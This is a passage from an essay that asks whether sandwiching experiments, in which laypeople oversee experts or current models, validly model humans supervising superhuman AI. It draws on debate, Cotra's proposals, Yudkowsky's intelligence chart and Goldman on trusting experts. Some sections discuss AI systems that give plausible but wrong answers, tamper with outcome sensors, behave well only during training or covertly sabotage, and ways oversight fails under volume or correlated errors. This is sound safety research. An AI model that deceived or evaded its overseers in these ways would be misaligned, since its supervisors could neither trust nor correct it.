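# Whether expertise gaps between humans validly model the gap between humans and superhuman AI

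## What sandwiching is, and what the comparison claims

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors at a task. Developers train most current systems partly on human judgments. A person reads two answers and marks the better one, and training pushes the system towards answers of that kind. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better. Researchers are looking for methods that would still work when people can't, such as having AI systems criticise each other's answers in front of a human, or splitting a hard question into parts that a human can check.

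Such methods are difficult to test. When *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) laid out an experimental programme for the field, no AI system broadly exceeded human abilities. Researchers therefore test the methods on a smaller gap. They recruit people who know less than some expert or current model, have them try to supervise the stronger party, and compare the outcome with what experts know to be right. The proxy gap is the difference in ability or information inside the experiment, and the target gap is the difference between humans and a future superhuman AI. Whether findings about the proxy gap hold for the target gap is an open question. A developer who wrongly assumes they do may rely on a supervision method in a situation where nobody can see it failing.

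### The supervision problem

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can contribute to the training. In some tasks, a person can show the machine what to do, such as how to label an image or pick up a block. In others, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success. For example, nobody can demonstrate a backflip in an unfamiliar robot body, but anyone can see whether the robot landed it. In a third group, the person cannot recognise success either, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the answer contains a flaw too subtle to notice.

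Training on human ratings can go wrong even if the system has no intent to deceive. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate highest. It could then learn to give answers that sound right but are wrong in ways people miss.

Testing a new supervision method runs into the same problem, because no one can check whether the method picked the correct answer if no one can tell which answer is correct. Irving and Askell noted that the questions that most need such methods have no independent source of truth to score answers against. They proposed starting in domains where the experimenter knows the answer and the supervisor does not.

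### One case, step by step

When Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021, she used the example of a model that writes short computer programs. Software engineers first train the model with their own demonstrations and feedback, which establishes how well it can perform under competent supervision. Then people who cannot code try to get the model to perform as well, using a process of their own.

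The non-coders cannot read the programs, so they need indirect methods. They might train a second model to explain technical terms, split a program into small parts and divide these among many people, or have the model justify each step in words they understand. They might also ask the model the same question several times and distrust whatever changes between answers. They are not allowed to consult the engineers or anything engineers have written. The engineers return only at the end, to examine what the non-coders' process produced.

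The model's ability lies between that of the two groups, hence the name. Bowman and colleagues describe three roles:

- The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but lack some skill or knowledge without which they cannot do it reliably or oversee a model doing it.
- The model has most or all of the needed skill, but does not reliably apply it when someone simply asks.
- The experts have everything they need to judge the work, and serve only as a reference for scoring it. A set of known correct answers can take their place.

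The non-coders have to draw out a programming ability that the model already has. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a moderate amount of good training data would make it perform the task, and this model meets that definition. The non-coders also have to know when they have succeeded, which is harder. In the inner loop of the design, they adjust the model until they are convinced that it works, and only then do the experts tell them whether they were right. The outer loop repeats this process with better methods. Bowman and colleagues eventually want to remove the outer loop, so that non-experts succeed on the first attempt without expert feedback, because none will exist for a superhuman system.

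Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways in their first experiment. Participants could talk with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. They argue that success through conversation alone is nearly as good as success in the full design. Without experts, however, the experiment could not measure the best performance the model would have reached under expert supervision.

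### From human debaters to real models

The idea behind sandwiching predates the term. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two capable parties argue for opposing answers before a judge, who picks the winner. They hoped that lying would prove harder than refuting a lie, but most AI systems at the time were weaker than people and far from able to argue freely in natural language. Their small test therefore gave the debaters more information than the judge, as a substitute for better reasoning. The debaters saw a picture of a digit, while the judge saw only a few of its pixels. To study whether people can judge reasoning more sophisticated than their own, a single sentence of the paper suggested debates between humans in fields where experts have much more time than the judge, access to a large amount of outside information, or expertise that the judge lacks.

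Irving and Askell turned this idea into a research programme. Designers of computer interfaces have long used a technique called the Wizard of Oz, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine that does not exist yet. Irving and Askell proposed doing the same openly, with two human experts as debaters and a layperson as judge. They argued that many of the ways a method like debate could fail come from the judge's biases and limited reasoning, which researchers can study without an advanced AI. Some of these weaknesses may also appear only in realistic conversation about questions of value, which machines at the time could not hold. They also argued that findings about people should remain valid as algorithms change, because humans will stay the same.

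They acknowledged that a good proxy task is hard to find. The experimenter must know the true answer, and the false answer must look plausible to the judge. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check some facts, since nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip that stays hidden. No debater should be able to write a complete proof within the length limit. A debater's manner should not reveal a lie, because an AI would not have the same manner.

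This last condition is easy to break. In an informal game, two people argued over whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, before a judge who could not see it. The honest player usually won. But Irving and Askell noticed that a judge could ruin the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because a person inventing details struggles to keep up. There is no reason to expect this trick to work on a machine. They similarly worried that experts, who spend their careers trying to tell the truth, may be poor at constructing a consistent falsehood.

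By 2021 language models could fill the stronger role themselves. Cotra's leading example was health advice from GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model. GPT-3 had probably learned enough about symptoms and remedies to give better advice than strangers on the internet, but it was trained to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation may well be a stranger's bad advice. She was interested in what she called "fuzzy" tasks, where no simple formula can score the result. Machines play Go better than any human, but its rules determine who wins, so it is a poor test on that count. Her other candidates were long answers to physics or economics questions, overseen by people who know very little of the subject, and translation between English and French, overseen by people fluent in only one of the two.

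When real models play the stronger role, the experimenter sees a machine's own errors rather than a person's imitation of them. But the experimenter also gives up some control, since a helpful model may never try to mislead anyone. Bowman and colleagues regard debate as a good fit with sandwiching because debate pushes a model assigned the wrong answer to make the best case for it.

### The comparison as a proportion

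All these designs rest on the claim that the non-expert is to the expert or the model as humanity is to superhuman AI. Bowman and colleagues call the two situations "analogous" in that people in both have many tools, including a capable AI they cannot trust, but no straightforward way to be certain that any given decision is correct.

The left side of the proportion can be filled in several ways.

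| Design | Who plays humanity | Who plays the superhuman AI | What scores the result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching with a model | People without training in the field | A current model | Experts or an answer key | Knowledge |
| Expert debate | A lay judge | Two human experts | An answer the experts agree on | Knowledge, some reasoning |
| Hidden text or picture | People who may not see it | People or models who can | The full text or picture | Information |
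| Weak model as judge | A smaller or older model | A stronger model | An answer key | Mixed |

Every row has an entry under scoring, but the right side of the proportion has none, because when humanity supervises a superhuman AI, there is no expert to do the scoring.

The last column matters because "less capable" covers several different conditions. In an information gap, one side has seen facts or a text that the other has not, and sharing them closes the gap, whatever each side's abilities. In a knowledge gap, one side has learned a field that the other has not but could, as the non-coder could by taking a course. In a reasoning gap, one side can make or follow inferences that the other cannot, even with the same facts, so disclosure does not close it. One side may also be better at persuading people regardless of the truth, or may produce work faster than the other can read it.

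Sound reasoning can sometimes make up for a lack of knowledge. Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge who has never studied category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. If this judge is told that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique, the judge can see that the free functor must be unique without knowing what any of the nouns mean. Irving and colleagues worry that reasoning would not always be enough. To weigh several lines of evidence, a judge may need to understand how probabilities combine, and an advanced system might rely on methods of inference as unfamiliar to us as probability is to someone who has never encountered it. The system would then have to convince people that the method is sound before using it in an argument, and that might be impossible. The volume of argument is a separate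 problem. They imagine a debate of a hundred statements, of which the judge can hold only three in mind at a time.

Most sandwiching experiments use an information gap or a knowledge gap, because those are the gaps researchers can arrange between people. The gap between humans and superhuman AI probably includes every kind of gap at once. Success with non-coders is evidence about a gap that a course could close, but no course exists to teach people what a superhuman system knows.

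### The step past the best human

In an appendix, Cotra considered what happens when no human is better than the model. She said she was very unsure, but her starting assumption was continuity. If a set of methods lets less capable people reproduce the judgments of more capable people, in several domains and for supervisors at several levels of ability, then there is no particular reason to think the methods stop working when models go from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. If that is right, researchers could do most of the development while experts can still check it.

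She added the condition that the tools assisting the weaker group must not contain the stronger group's expertise. If engineers write the checklist that the non-coders use, the engineers have in effect supervised the model, and nobody could write such a checklist for a superhuman system.

The argument is reasonable for a small step, from an AI just below the best human to one just above. There is no obvious reason why a supervision method's success would depend on whether the best living programmer is slightly better or slightly worse than the model. But the argument does not justify the same conclusion for an AI as far above the best expert as the expert is above a layperson, let alone further. Reaching that level would take many such steps, and once the AI has passed the best human, no expert can confirm that the latest step went well. The argument also assumes that the method works across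 domains and levels of ability, which a single experiment with one group of non-experts on one task does not show.

Cotra suggested three checks for capabilities beyond those of human experts. The first is to give both laypeople and experts the best available assistance and see whether they train models that behave alike, since with good methods the individual's own expertise should hardly matter. The second uses hindsight, for example by comparing a stock-picking model trained on human judgments with one trained on what prices did over the following year. The third is to develop tools for looking inside a model and test them on a system such as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, by seeing whether professional players learn anything new from it. She did not expect hindsight to keep working, because strong enough systems could tamper with the cameras and sensors used to measure outcomes.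 She also granted that her proposals were not designed to catch a system that behaves well only because it knows it is in training.

### What it would take for the model to be valid

Social scientists call this a problem of external validity. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, takes a definition of the term from the methodological literature, as the extent to which an effect "holds over variations in persons, settings, treatments ...". Philosophers of science more often speak of extrapolation, which Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, treats as a synonym. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, traces many difficulties of research on language models to the limits of extrapolation. Sandwiching is a clear instance because it changes the person, the setting and the stronger party all at once.

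According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the economist John Maynard Keynes divided an analogy into three parts in 1921. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between source and target, and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy covers features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. In sandwiching, the positive analogy includes the supervisors, who in both cases are human and cannot verify the work directly. The negative analogy includes the lack of experts in the superhuman case and the ability of a non-expert in the experiment to catch up by studying. The main question, whether the method that helped in the experiment would help against a superhuman system, belongs to the neutral analogy.

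The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Horizontal relations are similarities across the columns. Vertical relations hold within a column, and the most important are causal. The standard example is an eighteenth-century argument for life on other planets. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, turn on an axis, have at least one moon and are subject to gravity, so Mars may also have life. These similarities are real, but the argument is very weak because none of them has much to do with why Earth supports life. Sandwiching results need the same scrutiny. Suppose honest debaters beat dishonest ones in an experiment. The cause may well also be present with superhuman AI if they won because true claims are easier to defend, but it will not be if they won because human liars are slow, however many other features match.

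But checking whether the causes match requires some knowledge of the target, which can make the reasoning circular. The philosopher Daniel Steel, building on earlier work by LaFollette and Shanks, named this problem the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi explains it with policy trials. Suppose a trial shows that small loans raise household welfare in one population, and that older people put more of the money into durable goods. Before predicting the effect elsewhere, an analyst has to check people's ages and investment habits there, and whether anything counteracts the benefit. With enough such checks, the analyst could work out the effect from the new population alone, making the original trial redundant. Khosrowi's *Extrapolation of causal effects* argues that recent strategies from econometrics fall into this circle. Sandwiching runs the same risk. To establish that a layperson facing an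 expert resembles humanity facing a superhuman AI, it seems that one must already know how people fare against a superhuman AI, which the experiment was meant to find out.

The circle is less tight than that suggests. Khosrowi treats it as a matter of degree, so the useful question is how much the original evidence still contributes once all the supporting knowledge is in. Only the AI half of the target is unknown. The people who would supervise a superhuman AI are the same kind of people who take part in today's experiments, as Irving and Askell stressed, so their biases and their ability to follow an argument can be studied now. Steel proposed escaping the circle by comparing only the later stages of the mechanisms in the two populations, and a defender of sandwiching could try something similar. Whatever happens inside a superhuman system, it can influence a verdict only through something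 that a person reads and evaluates. The defender could then assume less about the AI, but still wouldn't know what the person would be reading.

### Four conclusions, and what each one assumes

How closely an expertise gap between humans must resemble the gap between humans and superhuman AI depends on the conclusion being drawn. Khosrowi notes that predicting that a policy will have some effect elsewhere requires weaker assumptions than predicting the size of that effect. Researchers draw at least four conclusions from experiments on proxy gaps, and some of these likewise require weaker assumptions than others.

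The most ambitious claim is that people who use a method will reach the right verdict on a superhuman system with some stated reliability. This holds only if everything that produced the method's success in the experiment is also present in the superhuman case, and nothing new there defeats it. Irving and Askell called this kind of generalisation "a hard ask". They worried mainly about false positives, where a method passes the experiment but in fact fails.

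Negative results carry over more easily. If people cannot supervise an expert with a method, they probably cannot use it to supervise something far more capable. Irving and Askell therefore thought that a negative result might be more believable than a positive one, and so more valuable. This inference assumes that supervising the superhuman system is at least as hard as supervising the expert, and that the experiment tested the method fairly. The test can be unfair, as it was in their own first expert debate, where the layperson judging picked the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question that the honest debater never noticed. In a second debate, on a different question, they let judges ask questions throughout, and all the judges chose correctly. Someone who had stopped after the first debate would have blamed the method for a fault in the format. A superhuman system might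 also explain things much better than any human expert, in which case some failures seen with human experts would not recur.

A researcher may claim only that one method beats another. This claim holds even if the absolute scores change, as long as the order stays the same, and Irving and Askell judged such relative results more likely to last. They are probably right in general, but the order can flip when one method leads because of a peculiarity of the proxy. For example, a debate format with quick-fire questions might do best with human debaters but lose its whole advantage with machines.

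The fourth conclusion, on which Cotra put considerable weight, is that researchers gain practice. She expected the success of future methods to depend partly on details such as which judges researchers hire, how much they train them, how they phrase the questions and how they combine conflicting verdicts. Teams that have worked through these details on current models will have tools and habits ready for later ones. This conclusion only requires the proxy to resemble the target in its working procedures, so it can be true even if every method tested so far would fail against a superhuman AI.

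## Whether people and superhuman AI lie on one scale of ability

Sandwiching treats a layperson, an expert and a superhuman AI as points on one scale of ability. The gap between layperson and expert and the gap between humans and superhuman AI are then both distances, and an experiment is more informative the closer they are in size. Some critics accept the scale but think all humans are so close together on it that the gap between any two of them is not a useful model of the gap between humans and superhuman AI. Others deny that there is a single scale.

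### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known argument that humans sit close together on the scale of intelligence comes from *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. He contrasts two charts. The first shows intelligence as people meet it in everyday life, with a "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. The second places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left of a line that continues far to the right.

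He puts the two humans side by side because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences between them. Human and chimpanzee brains differ much more in design. He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot, and that our descendants may not see much difference either.

He gives less evidence about the right-hand side of the line. He thinks human brains do physics very inefficiently because they evolved for hunting and for arguing over food. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration. If an important insight takes five minutes, a month of sixteen-hour days has room for 5,760 of them, and no scientist has anywhere near that many. His examples of what might sit far to the right, such as a brain the size of a planet, come from science fiction, and he admits that generalising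 from fiction is a fallacy. These arguments make it plausible that minds much better than Einstein's are possible, but they don't show how much better. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the chart at a conference in 2006, objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

If the chart is correct, a sandwiching experiment in which non-coders oversee a model with a software engineer's skills would cover only a small part of the scale, and the result might not hold at higher levels of ability. Humans supervising a superhuman AI would be more like a chimpanzee supervising Einstein, and no amount of training or assistance would enable a chimpanzee to assess a paper on relativity.

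But this conclusion holds only if supervision becomes harder in proportion to the distance on Yudkowsky's chart. His essay does not argue for this, because he was not writing about supervision. Most laypeople can't assess a paper on relativity, although their brains are almost the same as Einstein's. If supervision already becomes very hard within the human range, experiments in that range may run into some of the same obstacles that make superhuman AI hard to supervise.

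### How wide the human range is

*The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, distinguishes how well a mind performs from how hard it would be to build a machine that performs as well. It argues that the range of human performance is wide compared with the range below it. On most tasks, people range from complete inability to the best in the world. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the largest group. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These people had all chosen their fields, so the general population presumably varies even more.

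Machines have also been slow to cross the range of human ability in several games, which suggests that the range is wider than Yudkowsky drew it. In 1952 a checkers program could challenge a respectable amateur, but no program beat the second-highest-rated player in history until 1994. Chess and Go programs also took decades. In the quiz show Jeopardy, AI went from the lower end of champion level to beating the world's best in two or three years, though AI Impacts guesses that the progress from beginner level would have taken at least a decade.

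AI Impacts notes that most of these examples are board games, and that tenfold differences in output may come from learning or non-cognitive skills instead of general ability. The second caveat matters for sandwiching because a difference that comes from learning is a knowledge gap. Even a very wide human range could consist mostly of gaps that a course would close.

The anatomical argument is also weak because the smartest people may be better instances of a design that everyone shares. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, illustrates this with a yard full of rocket cars that look nearly identical, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The slow ones have broken fuel tanks, which an afternoon of tinkering would fix. A car built from scratch that matches the slow ones may still be two centuries of engineering away from matching the fastest.

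Grace suggests harmful mutations as one source of such differences. New mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them. This balance would produce a spread of ability no matter how hard it is to design a better brain. The similarity of human brains therefore doesn't show that the range of human ability is narrow, or that AI will cross it quickly. As an extreme case, she notes that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living person's.

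Her argument supports sandwiching less than it might seem to. If experts are better instances of the design they share with laypeople, then a superhuman AI, which would have a different design, would differ from people in a way that no expert does. AI Impacts also leaves open how far the space of possible intelligence extends above humans. Even if the human range is wide compared with the range below it, it could be narrow compared with the range above, which is where the gap between humans and superhuman AI lies.

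### The choice of units

Whether a gap counts as wide or narrow also depends on the unit. Suppose a layperson answers 50 percent of a set of questions correctly, an expert 90 percent and an AI 99.9 percent. The table shows these scores on two scales. The first is the number of correct answers, and the second is the number of tenfold reductions in error rate, starting from 100 percent, needed to reach the score.

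| | Correct answers | Tenfold cuts in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 50% | 0.3 |
| Expert | 90% | 1.0 |
| AI | 99.9% | 3.0 |
| Distance from layperson to expert | 40 points | 0.7 |
| Distance from expert to AI | 9.9 points | 2.0 |

The performances are the same in both columns, but the gap between the two humans is four times as large as the gap between the expert and the AI when measured in percentage points, and about a third as large when measured in tenfold cuts.

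The choice of unit can turn a fairly reassuring extrapolation into an alarming one. Suppose that, with some supervision method, the layperson reaches the right verdict 90 percent of the time when overseeing a person who scores 70 percent, and 80 percent of the time when overseeing the expert. If the horizontal axis shows percentage points, a straight line through these two results predicts about 75 percent for overseeing the AI. If the axis shows tenfold cuts in the error rate, the line predicts 38 percent, which is worse than guessing between two answers.

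The same ambiguity affects claims about Einstein. One could say that he was slightly more intelligent than his colleagues and that slight differences in intelligence produce enormous differences in achievement in physics, or that he was vastly more intelligent and achievement in physics is proportional to intelligence. Both descriptions predict the same discoveries, so his work can't show which is right.

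When early critics raised this point, Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently biased unit, such as the number of times someone has invented general relativity, can make any gap look enormous. He thought the issue was whether a natural scale from some non-human perspective, such as a chimpanzee's, would put Einstein so far ahead. That is a fair answer to someone who picks a unit to exaggerate Einstein's lead, but sandwiching needs a unit in which the success of supervision changes regularly as the gap grows, and his reply doesn't provide one. Researchers can look for such a unit by trying the same method on gaps of many sizes, but even if they find one, they will have checked it only for the gaps they tested.

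### The chart after large language models

Large language models spent years performing better than many people at some intellectual work and worse at other work, whereas many readers of the chart had expected AI to pass the whole human range almost at once. In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein. In his defence, he said that the stretch between them was less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

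The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris welcomed the admission. He had thought the chart was the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his circle being wrong about how AI would go, and he wanted to know how the admission changed the rest of Yudkowsky's views. Others were puzzled that anyone saw a mistake. They understood the chart to be about the room above Einstein, and to mean that we can infer little about the differences that are possible from the differences we know from daily life. On their reading, this holds however long engineers take to get AI from village idiot to Einstein. Shlegeris accepted that he had confused the two claims. Yudkowsky then confirmed that he had meant only the time AI takes to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, and that he had not changed his mind about the space above Einstein.

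Some participants also defended the claim that AI would cross the human range quickly. Language models learn from human writing, which contains far more ordinary work than brilliant work, so their slow climb may reflect the training data more than the distance between the two humans. Or their enormous knowledge may make up for mediocre reasoning, in which case their test scores place them too high on the chart. On either account, a different kind of AI might still cross the range quickly. Critics answered that people in the older debates had spoken of weeks or even hours, so a crossing that takes years counts against their prediction.

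A slow crossing of the human range helps sandwiching, because Cotra's argument from small steps works best when researchers can practise on many intermediate systems while experts can still score the results. But we cannot tell from AI's progress through that range how far ability can extend beyond Einstein's, which determines how large the target gap could become.

### Strange intelligence

Some participants in that exchange doubted that intelligence is a real quantity, but most of the arguments about the chart assumed that it is. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this assumption, which they call the linear model. In this model, all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. AI progresses from narrow programs that do one thing well, through general intelligence at about the human level, to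 superintelligence, which exceeds people in practically every domain.

They first argue that to rank systems on one scale, someone would have to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type counts, score every system on each and combine the scores. For any index built this way, there is another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They also call the human level a poor landmark, because people keep revising what counts as reaching it and because it favours the tasks humans happen to be good at. Humans learn language easily but are slow at arithmetic and can hold very little in working memory.

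A ranking might still be justified if a single underlying ability explained performance across tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one exists, even in people, citing the psychologist Howard Gardner's argument that humans have a set of more specific capacities. IQ scores may correlate with broader abilities in humans, but language models can beat the human average on IQ tests without showing a comparable ability to deal with the real world. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are so many possible goals and environments, and performance in one may be a poor guide to performance in another, a single number would lose most of the information.

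Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" or "strange" depending on how closely it resembles ours. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is the strangest we have met so far. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with surprising failures, sometimes within one domain. Their main example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures. These recognise objects in a huge range of conditions, but researchers can make them mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Critics often conclude that the programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation in a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that classifiers respond consistently to image features that people can't see. Humans make perceptual mistakes too, such as falling for optical illusions, and nobody takes these as proof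 that humans lack intelligence.

If they are right, a human expert is a poor stand-in for a superhuman AI, because the expert's strengths and weaknesses follow a pattern the judge knows. People expect someone who can solve the hard part of a problem to get the easy part right. When a system doesn't follow that pattern, a judge who spot-checks its easy steps, or assumes that brilliant work contains no silly errors, may make mistakes that a debate between human experts would never reveal. A current language model is a better stand-in in this respect, because its strengths and weaknesses already differ from the human pattern.

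A strange system may also explain itself badly even when it tries to be clear. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that another intelligence might organise its knowledge using different distinctions from ours, as well as know different things. Two humans in an experiment usually share most of their concepts, and the expert can teach the rest. If an AI relied on distinctions no person draws, a judge would be assessing a translation of its reasoning into human concepts and couldn't tell what the translation left out.

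Even without a single scale of ability, systems can still be compared on a single task. If one system finds every fault in a program that another finds, and others too, it is better at finding faults whatever weights anyone prefers. Researchers can therefore describe a gap in fault-finding and study how supervision changes as the gap widens. However, they cannot assume that the result applies to chemistry or law on the grounds that the AI there is "equally far" above its supervisor. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some strengths that even very capable machines lack, which supervisors could use.

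### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats general ability as something one can compare, but distinguishes three forms of superiority. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds organised so well that together they far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as humans are smarter than other animals.

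People can reproduce modest versions of the speed and collective forms. An expert with a month to prepare has a speed advantage over a judge with an hour, and a team of experts has a collective advantage over a judge working alone. The quality form is harder to reproduce. Its nearest human equivalent is a reasoning gap, such as the one between a mathematician and someone who can't follow the proof even with every definition to hand. But both people belong to a species that can do mathematics, whereas a few more lessons would not bring an animal that lacks language up to human ability.

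Some people think nothing could surpass humans in the way humans surpass other animals, because humans are already general reasoners. A person with enough paper can carry out any explicit procedure one step at a time, so a person could in principle compute by hand anything a computer can compute. They see language and mathematics as the decisive step, with no further step of that kind remaining. On this view, a superintelligence would have more memory, more speed and fewer lapses of attention, but a patient human could also reach and check any conclusion it reached. If so, the gap between humans and superhuman AI consists entirely of differences that already exist between people on a smaller scale, which is the most favorable case for sandwiching.

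A person who could check an argument in principle may be unable to do so in practice. Checking a billion steps at one per second, eight hours a day, would take about 95 years. Dividing the work among many people saves time, but then no one follows the whole argument, and errors accumulate. If a checker makes an average of one error per 10,000 steps, the chance of checking 100,000 steps without an error is about 1 in 22,000. Following every step also doesn't guarantee understanding. Someone could execute a program by hand for years without learning what it was for. Understanding why an argument works may require holding all of it in mind at once, which a person can't do with a thousand pages, even with a written copy to consult.

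It is also unclear who counts as a general reasoner. Some adults never master decimals however long they study. Either generality has a sharp threshold and some people are below it, or it comes in degrees and there is no obvious reason for them to stop at the best human. The claim about patient humans may well be true as a claim about what is computable. But a supervisor has to reach a verdict by a deadline, and a large enough difference in speed and memory can then have the same effect as a difference in quality.

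### Differences that no pair of people shows

At least one developer has relied on a comparison between AI and human staff. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. One premise was that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need the stealth of the best humans to do so. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, called the analogy weak because AI systems can act faster and at greater scale, are more likely to fail together, and may produce more than people can realistically review. They do not measure these differences, but experiments could imitate most of them to some extent.

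An experimenter can partly imitate an AI's greater speed by giving a human expert more time. A system that thinks ten thousand times as fast as a person does nearly fourteen months of human work in an hour. An experimenter could pay an expert to prepare for a year before a one-hour session, though few budgets would allow it. Speed during the conversation is harder to imitate, because a ten-second pause would give the same system the equivalent of more than a day to plan its reply. Adjourning after every question would give the expert that day, but it would also give the judge an extra day to think.

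Volume is easier to reproduce because it requires no superhuman ability. Researchers can hide faults in a body of work and increase the amount that reviewers must get through, while keeping the difficulty of each fault constant. Current models already create this condition outside the laboratory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. It quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Fewer comments do not prove that more errors get through, since cleaner code would also attract fewer. But it is plausible, as the paper warns, that the amount of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before any of it exceeds what an expert could understand. An experiment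 that gives the judge one answer and plenty of time does not test for this problem.

A second opinion is less useful when it comes from a copy of the same model. If eleven experts are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 99 percent of the time. If the eleven are instead copies of one model that all make the same mistakes, their majority is right only 80 percent of the time. Debate between copies has the same weakness, because neither debater will point out an error that both make. Researchers can study this directly by comparing copies of one model with a mixture of different models. They can imitate it with human experts by giving everyone the same false briefing, but then the experimenter chooses the shared error, whereas nobody can choose in advance which errors the copies of a future system will share.

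No human expert has mastered every field. To evaluate an argument that draws on chemistry, contract law and finance, a judge would have to consult three specialists, none of whom could assess the whole. An experimenter can imitate this breadth of knowledge by having a panel of experts answer under a single screen name. The panel would know more than any judge, but it would find a connection between two fields only if its members happened to discuss it, whereas a single system that knew both fields could find it alone.

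## How laypeople judge experts, and what they lean on

People often rely successfully on experts who know far more than they do. Patients take medicines they could not have chosen themselves, and passengers board aircraft whose designs they could not check. This reliance works largely because other human experts can vouch for the medicines and the aircraft. They could not vouch for an AI that surpassed them all, so this experience may be a limited guide to how humanity would cope with one.

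### Trusting without checking

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He concludes that a layperson can be justified in believing a claim by having good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it, even if the layperson could never follow the expert's reasons. Hardwig lost a "desperate" struggle with first-year calculus and suspects that no amount of effort would give him the evidence for relativity.

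He is less optimistic about checking whether someone is an expert. He might catch the more obvious quacks by asking the right questions, but he would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm that his doctor is incompetent. He can ask other doctors, but then his trust rests on a chain in which one expert vouches for another. The chain must end with someone who has the evidence, which would have to be an AI if no human can settle the question.

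Goldman's *Experts* (2001) considers the harder case of a novice who hears two experts disagree and must decide which to believe. The novice doesn't trust any opinions she has about the field, and she lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before she has to choose. A judge in a debate experiment is in almost exactly this position.

Goldman compares a novice judging between experts with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the event, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. This is an information gap, like the one in experiments where human debaters have read a story that the judge has not. When the experts' advantage is knowledge or reasoning, the novice needs other evidence about them. Goldman considers five sources: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their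 expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

### Goldman's five sources, applied to a superhuman AI

A novice can rarely judge an argument in the most direct way, by checking that its premises are true and that they support the conclusion. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, so she cannot tell from her own knowledge whether they are true, and the experts also dispute how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. But she can watch how the experts answer each other. If one rebuts every point and the other leaves points unanswered, she can infer that the first knows the subject better and is more likely to be right. Goldman considers this inconclusive, and he thinks quick, smooth answers are even weaker signs because a well-coached witness can give them too.

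This inference changes when two copies of one model debate. Both copies know the same things, so neither is the better expert. If one leaves points unanswered, a likely reason is that its answer is harder to defend, as the inventors of debate hoped. The debaters' performance could then be better evidence of which answer is right than it is between human experts of unequal skill. However, as the gap between the judge and the debaters widens, she can check fewer of their premises, and if both could answer every objection, she would have little basis for choosing between them.

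Agreement among experts seems to offer safety in numbers, but Goldman shows that it may add nothing. Suppose that expert X believes a claim H, and then expert Y agrees. By the rules of probability, the novice should multiply her odds on H by

P(X | H) / P(X | not-H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H),

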